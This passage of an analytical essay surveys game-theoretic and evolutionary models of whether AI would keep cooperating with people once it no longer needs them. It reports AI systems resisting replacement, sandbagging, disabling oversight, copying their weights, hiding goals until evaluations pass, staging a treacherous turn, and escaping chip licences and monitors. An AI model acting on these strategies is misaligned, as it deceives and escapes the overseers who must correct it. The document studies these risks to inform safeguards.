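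Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that a species that evolves slowly cannot easily change its behaviour, which lets it commit to threats and bargain more effectively. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, describe the game behind the result. Each side can insist on the arrangement it prefers or give way. If only one side insists, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, both get nothing, and if both give way, both get *k*.

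The value of *k* determines whether the slower or the faster side benefits. When *k* is 1.5, insisting pays only if fewer than a third of the other population insist. From most starting points, both sides therefore begin to give way, but the faster side does so sooner, and the slower side can then profit by insisting. When *k* is 0, insisting pays as long as fewer than two-thirds of the other population insist. The faster side is then usually the first to insist, and the slower side has to give way.

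Over longer periods, rare mutations can move the two populations from one arrangement to the other. Veller and colleagues found that when this happens, the length of a generation does not affect which side does better. A species can still gain from evolving slowly, but only if it is slow because selection acts on it weakly. AI's short generations alone would therefore give people no lasting advantage.

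Other models give mixed results. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2003) supports the more hopeful view, since in its model the fast-adapting species becomes highly cooperative while the slow one gives little in return. But in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013), Gokhale and Traulsen found that when many individuals interact at once, the faster-evolving species can gain the advantage even where the slower one would gain it in pairs. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015), rewards, differences in payoffs and differences in the number of partners can each shift the advantage from one side to the other. A single AI model may serve millions of people, so results for evenly matched pairs are a poor guide.

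It also isn't obvious that people adapt more slowly than AI systems. Their genes change slowly, but their laws and buying habits can change within a few years, and a company can change its prices overnight. Even if people do adapt more slowly, the Red King effect concerns how two partners divide the gains from cooperating, so it wouldn't help people once AI systems had nothing to gain from cooperating with them.

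## Agreements and safeguards made while AI still needs people

People probably have more leverage over AI now than they will later, so they could use that leverage to demand good terms for the future. An AI could easily agree to leave people a quarter of the world's resources in 2050, but if it no longer needed people by then, it might have no reason to keep the agreement.

### Why a rising power can't make credible promises

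The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) used this problem to explain why countries sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. Suppose two countries can share $100 million of oil income every year for ten years. The first country is stronger now and could seize all the oil. A war would destroy 30 per cent of the income, so the winner would get $70 million a year, or $700 million altogether. The second country will be stronger from next year, and it will then leave the first only $30 million a year.

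If the first country stays at peace, it can expect at most all of this year's income and $30 million in each of the next nine years, a total of $370 million. It therefore attacks. Both countries would have preferred a deal that gave the first $75 million every year to war, and the second would have promised one. But nothing would make the second country keep its promise once it was stronger, which is known as the *commitment problem*. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as wars that may have begun this way.

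Mohseni applies the problem to AI in a two-period model. People first reach a deal with a fairly weak AI. They can then halt AI progress and keep that deal, or let the AI grow more capable and then bargain again.

In the worked example, an uncaring AI at first needs people for 80 per cent of its output. Under Nash's rule, people get about 62 per cent of the resources, which gives them a welfare of 0.84, compared with 0.63 before AI. The AI achieves 0.76 units of its own goal. If people let the AI become 50 times as capable, its technology would let them keep that welfare with only 19 per cent of the resources, and the AI could achieve 81 units with the rest. Both sides could gain a great deal. But if the AI also acquired nearly all the bargaining power, people's welfare would fall to 0.39 while the AI still had a real use for them, and to 0.13 once it had none. People who foresaw this would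 halt progress, and the AI would get less than a hundredth of what it could have had.

Mohseni repeated the calculation for 1,681 combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power. In 65 per cent of them, people facing an uncaring AI halted progress that could have benefited both sides. With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rose to 86 per cent. An AI that cares this much gives people everything while it is weak, so people have more to lose, but it doesn't care enough to stay generous once it can do 50 times as much with the same resources. These halts disappeared only when alignment passed about 0.995. The percentages depend on the example's numbers, but the results show that moderate concern for people can make the commitment problem worse.

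Mohseni proves that wasteful halts would never happen if the AI could commit to a later share before it grew. That commitment would have to hold even though the AI might by then outthink the people enforcing it.

The model also treats humanity as a single decision-maker. In reality, a company that halted would lose business to its rivals. People may therefore be more likely to err by continuing than by halting.

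### Good behaviour while AI is weak

An AI that treats people well while it needs them might continue to do so after it stops needing them, but its earlier behaviour is weak evidence that it will. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed. Similarly, an employee who plans to rob their bank has a reason to behave well until the manager gives them the keys.

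Suppose half of all AI systems care about people, and 99 per cent of those behave well for ten years. If the uncaring half need people, perhaps 95 per cent of them behave well too. Ten years of good behaviour would then raise the chance that a system cares only from 50 to 51 per cent.

A system's behaviour is much more informative when it could gain from mistreating people. If only 20 per cent of uncaring systems behaved well in such situations, the chance that a well-behaved system cares about people would rise to 83 per cent. But good behaviour is only strong evidence if the system believes the opportunity is real, and some systems can already recognise a test.

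Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models then made subtle mistakes on purpose, tried to disable their oversight, or tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another computer. In another experiment, researchers deliberately created a misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned that it should hide its goal until it had passed its evaluations. Models can evidently behave this way, but such experiments are a poor guide to how often they would in ordinary use.

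A population of AI systems could produce a similar turn even if none of them planned it. In Lo and Zhao's model, harsh penalties can cause systems that merely look helpful to displace the rest. When the penalties end, looking helpful is no longer an advantage, and people discover how the systems had been behaving all along.

Halting every highly capable AI would also encourage aligned and misaligned systems alike to hide their ability. People might keep running systems that looked ordinary, even knowing that some were hiding it. In Mohseni's model, suppose people gain 1 from running an ordinary system, expect to lose 2 from running a highly capable one, and catch 40 per cent of those that hide. Running every system that looks ordinary is then worthwhile unless more than about 45 per cent of all systems are highly capable.

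Mohseni therefore recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. If people let a capable AI continue once it had shown that it was aligned, an aligned AI would have a reason to reveal its ability. But this requires a reliable test of alignment, and an AI planning a treacherous turn would also try to pass it.

### Letting AI make contracts and own property

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to make peace more beneficial than conflict. At present an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system has good reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is switched off. The company gains from the replacement, but everyone is at risk if the AI fights back. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side does better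 by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict.

They reject two simpler remedies. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, since it already expects the company to switch it off. A right not to be switched off isn't credible, because people could withdraw it as soon as it became burdensome.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies already can. They use a trade between a buyer and a seller to show why this might help. If both keep the bargain, each gets a payoff of 3. If one takes the goods or money and gives nothing in return, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If they don't trade, each has 1. Without a court, cheating is always the better choice, so nobody trades. If a court makes the cheat pay the price and the costs of the case, cheating yields only 2, and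 both do better by keeping the bargain.

A contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be useless, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. Courts could handle ordinary trades, which are smaller, such as people giving an AI computing power to use as it liked in exchange for a cancer cure. Salib and Goldstein argue that both sides would come to expect far more from years of such trades than from seizing what exists today. Their argument depends on how AI systems behave, not on whether they have feelings. Giving AI systems rights could also make it possible to impose duties on them, since a court can fine an AI only if it has something to lose.

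An AI with money could spend it on robots and on computers outside its developer's control. It could then end the dependence that makes trade worthwhile and escape its developer's sanctions.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI, which could resist people but might not defeat them. They accept that the most powerful systems might neither need people nor risk anything by attacking them. They expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for a long time, but being useful doesn't guarantee people enough to live on.

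Peace could also end before trade became worthless. Suppose an AI could seize people's property at any time, gaining 60 units, and valued next year's gains 5 per cent less than this year's. Waiting a year would then make the seizure worth 3 units less to it. If nothing else restrained it, the AI would keep trading only while a year's trade was worth more than 3 units. People who expected this would have a reason to act first. Trade can therefore postpone the commitment problem, perhaps for a long time, but doesn't solve it.

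### Relying on a law that binds everyone

Robin Hanson proposes that people could live on retirement income, such as rent and dividends, under a law that also binds robots. They wouldn't have to sell anything, as they would if they relied on trade. The best reason to think this could last is that AI systems would want secure property in their dealings with each other. If one AI seized people's land, other AIs might fear for their own and resist it.

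This protects people only if AI systems can't treat human owners differently from other owners, and legal systems have often made such distinctions. Slave-owning states reliably enforced contracts between free people while denying enslaved people almost every right.

Mohseni points out that somebody also has to enforce the law once people no longer can. If AI systems enforce it, people depend on how much those systems care. If developers build respect for the law into every AI, that is itself a form of alignment. It might be easier to achieve, since respecting a few property rules seems simpler than caring about human welfare in general. In that case, people would need less alignment under Hanson's proposal, but they would still need some.

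### Keeping AI dependent on purpose

If AI's dependence on people gives people leverage, they could try to preserve that dependence. A government could reserve certain steps in making chips or running power stations for people, or require chips to stop working unless people regularly renew a licence.

A law requiring people to do a job doesn't make AI need them for it. If robots could do the job equally well, an AI willing to break the law could replace the workers at once. The law would still give people wages, practice and a chance to notice trouble. But to keep AI dependent on them, people would have to prevent it from acquiring the necessary skills or machines, and so give up what those machines would have produced.

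Competition would make it difficult to keep people in every important step. Suppose two data-centre companies start out the same size. One grows by 30 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in those steps and grows by 25 per cent. After ten years, the second company's share of their combined business has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. A law could slow every company in a country equally, but companies elsewhere would then outgrow them. An international agreement could prevent that, though each country would gain by secretly breaking it.

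Licensed chips work only while people keep renewing their permission, so an AI running on them would depend on people until somebody found a way around the licence. Some plasmids create a similar dependence by leaving a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antitoxin in their hosts, so the host needs the plasmid to keep making more antitoxin. But an AI would have as much reason to take control of the licences as to protect the people who issued them. It could also try to build its own chips.

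A chip licence would give the AI nothing it couldn't have had if licences weren't required, so the AI would gain by escaping the requirement. Something similar happened in the experiment with two strains of *E. coli*, where researchers had created the bacteria's dependence by deleting genes, and one strain evolved a way round it under stress. Licences could still delay an escape by several years, because a new chip industry takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. But whoever issued them would gain power over other people as well as over AI.

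An AI might also keep some people as insurance. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an AI that keeps people to repair its machines in case a disaster such as a solar flare disables its robots, but concedes that the AI could probably design something else for the job. Few people would choose the arrangement the essay expects, in which the AI keeps as few people as possible, controls whether they have children, and conditions them to be content.

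### Conditional mutualism under governance

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes *conditional mutualism under governance*, in which institutions keep the relationship beneficial to both sides and ensure people can undo mistakes. These institutions would release AI systems in stages, audit them, monitor them in operation, and keep the ability to return to an earlier version. As a small example, OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o because the old version still existed and people still controlled which one ran.

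Chakraborty simulates how human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict affect each other over time. A *coexistence index* is high when people, AI and governance are all doing well and conflict is low. A *domination index* is high when AI has a large advantage over people and their institutions.

| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
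| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Excessive governance prevented domination, but it also prevented most of the benefits. It also made society more fragile, with recovery from a shock to its institutions taking more than eleven times as long as under moderate governance.

Chakraborty also ran 1,225 simulations with different starting levels of AI development and governance. About 53 per cent ended in coexistence, 41 per cent in domination by AI, and 7 per cent in a stable state with little benefit. AI usually dominated if it was highly developed at the start, and the initial strength of governance mattered less. This is a reason to build institutions early, although Chakraborty chose the model's numbers for illustration and didn't estimate them from data.

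The simulations can't show whether governance would work on an AI that needed nothing from people, because Chakraborty assumes that AI depends on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and that the strength of this dependence stays fixed as AI develops. Chakraborty also assumes that governance reduces conflict. Chakraborty proves that stronger governance makes society more stable, but "stable" here means only that society returns to the same state after a disturbance, and that state could be bad.

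An AI that no longer depended on people would need legal permission only if somebody could still enforce the law. People can also lose the ability to undo a change long before that point. For example, a hospital can stop using AI only while enough of its doctors can still do the job without it.

### Measures people could take now

The two models published in November 2026 lead to some practical recommendations. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people, keeping the ability to impose costs on it, securing commitments early, and drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. Lo and Zhao call for institutions that can evaluate AI systems and direct resources to those that really help people. Some of this has begun:

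| Measure | Who could carry it out | What has begun | What happens once AI needs nothing from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Track dependence | Researchers, with data from chip and power companies | Epoch AI has rated AI researchers' tasks, but Cotra's map of the whole supply chain is still a proposal | The warning has served its purpose |
| Keep the ability to impose costs | Governments, developers and data-centre owners | Developers can switch off systems on their own computers, and the EU's AI Act lets regulators restrict models | It is the only leverage left, and it weakens as AI's output grows |
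| Set terms early | Developers and governments | Developers have made a few promises to AI, but nobody knows how to bind a stronger AI | The terms last only if whatever binds the AI still holds |
| Use outside monitors | Governments and independent evaluators | Outside researchers investigated OpenAI's agents after the break-in at Hugging Face | Monitors may still see misbehaviour but be unable to stop it |
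| Reward helpful systems | Customers, governments and developers | Customers pay for AI that helps them, but rarely for help to others | Rewards lose their value if AI can supply itself |

The more independent AI has become, the more damage people need to be able to do to its output. Suppose, as before, that people need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. In Mohseni's model, an uncaring AI will agree to leave them more than a quarter only if their contribution to its output and the damage they could do together exceed a quarter of what it could produce. If it can do 90 per cent of its work without them, they have to be able to destroy more than 15 per cent of its potential output.

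Keeping the ability to switch an AI off could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI has a reason to attack partly because people can switch it off. The danger would be smaller if people threatened to do so only when the AI broke an agreement, and if the AI had good reason to believe they would otherwise leave it alone.

Outside monitors could work even if most AI systems were already misaligned. If the monitors in the earlier example came from outside, misaligned systems would lose an average of 40 per cent of their resources however common they were, while aligned ones would give up only 20 per cent, so the misaligned systems would die out. People are the obvious choice of outside monitor, but they can't review everything that thousands of agents do. An AI from another company could review much more, though it might have the same faults if both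 companies had trained their systems in similar ways.

Rewards need to be in place before people lose control over which systems get copied. In the earlier example, lineages that always help fell to about 8 per cent of their former relative size after one human generation without rewards. A second generation would leave them at 0.6 per cent. Rewards would still allow these lineages to recover, but Lo and Zhao note that recovery takes longer the further they have fallen.

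Setting terms early is the hardest measure to carry out. Promises from people to AI are easier to arrange than promises from AI to people. Anthropic, for example, has said it will keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which might give those models less reason to resist retirement.

An AI's promise is most reliable when the AI carries it out immediately. In the oil example, the rising country couldn't pay enough in advance because it had only one year's income to offer. AI can already give people some things that would be hard to take back, such as the design of a medicine or a better way to build a house. But people would have to keep defending land and energy against an AI that tried to take them.
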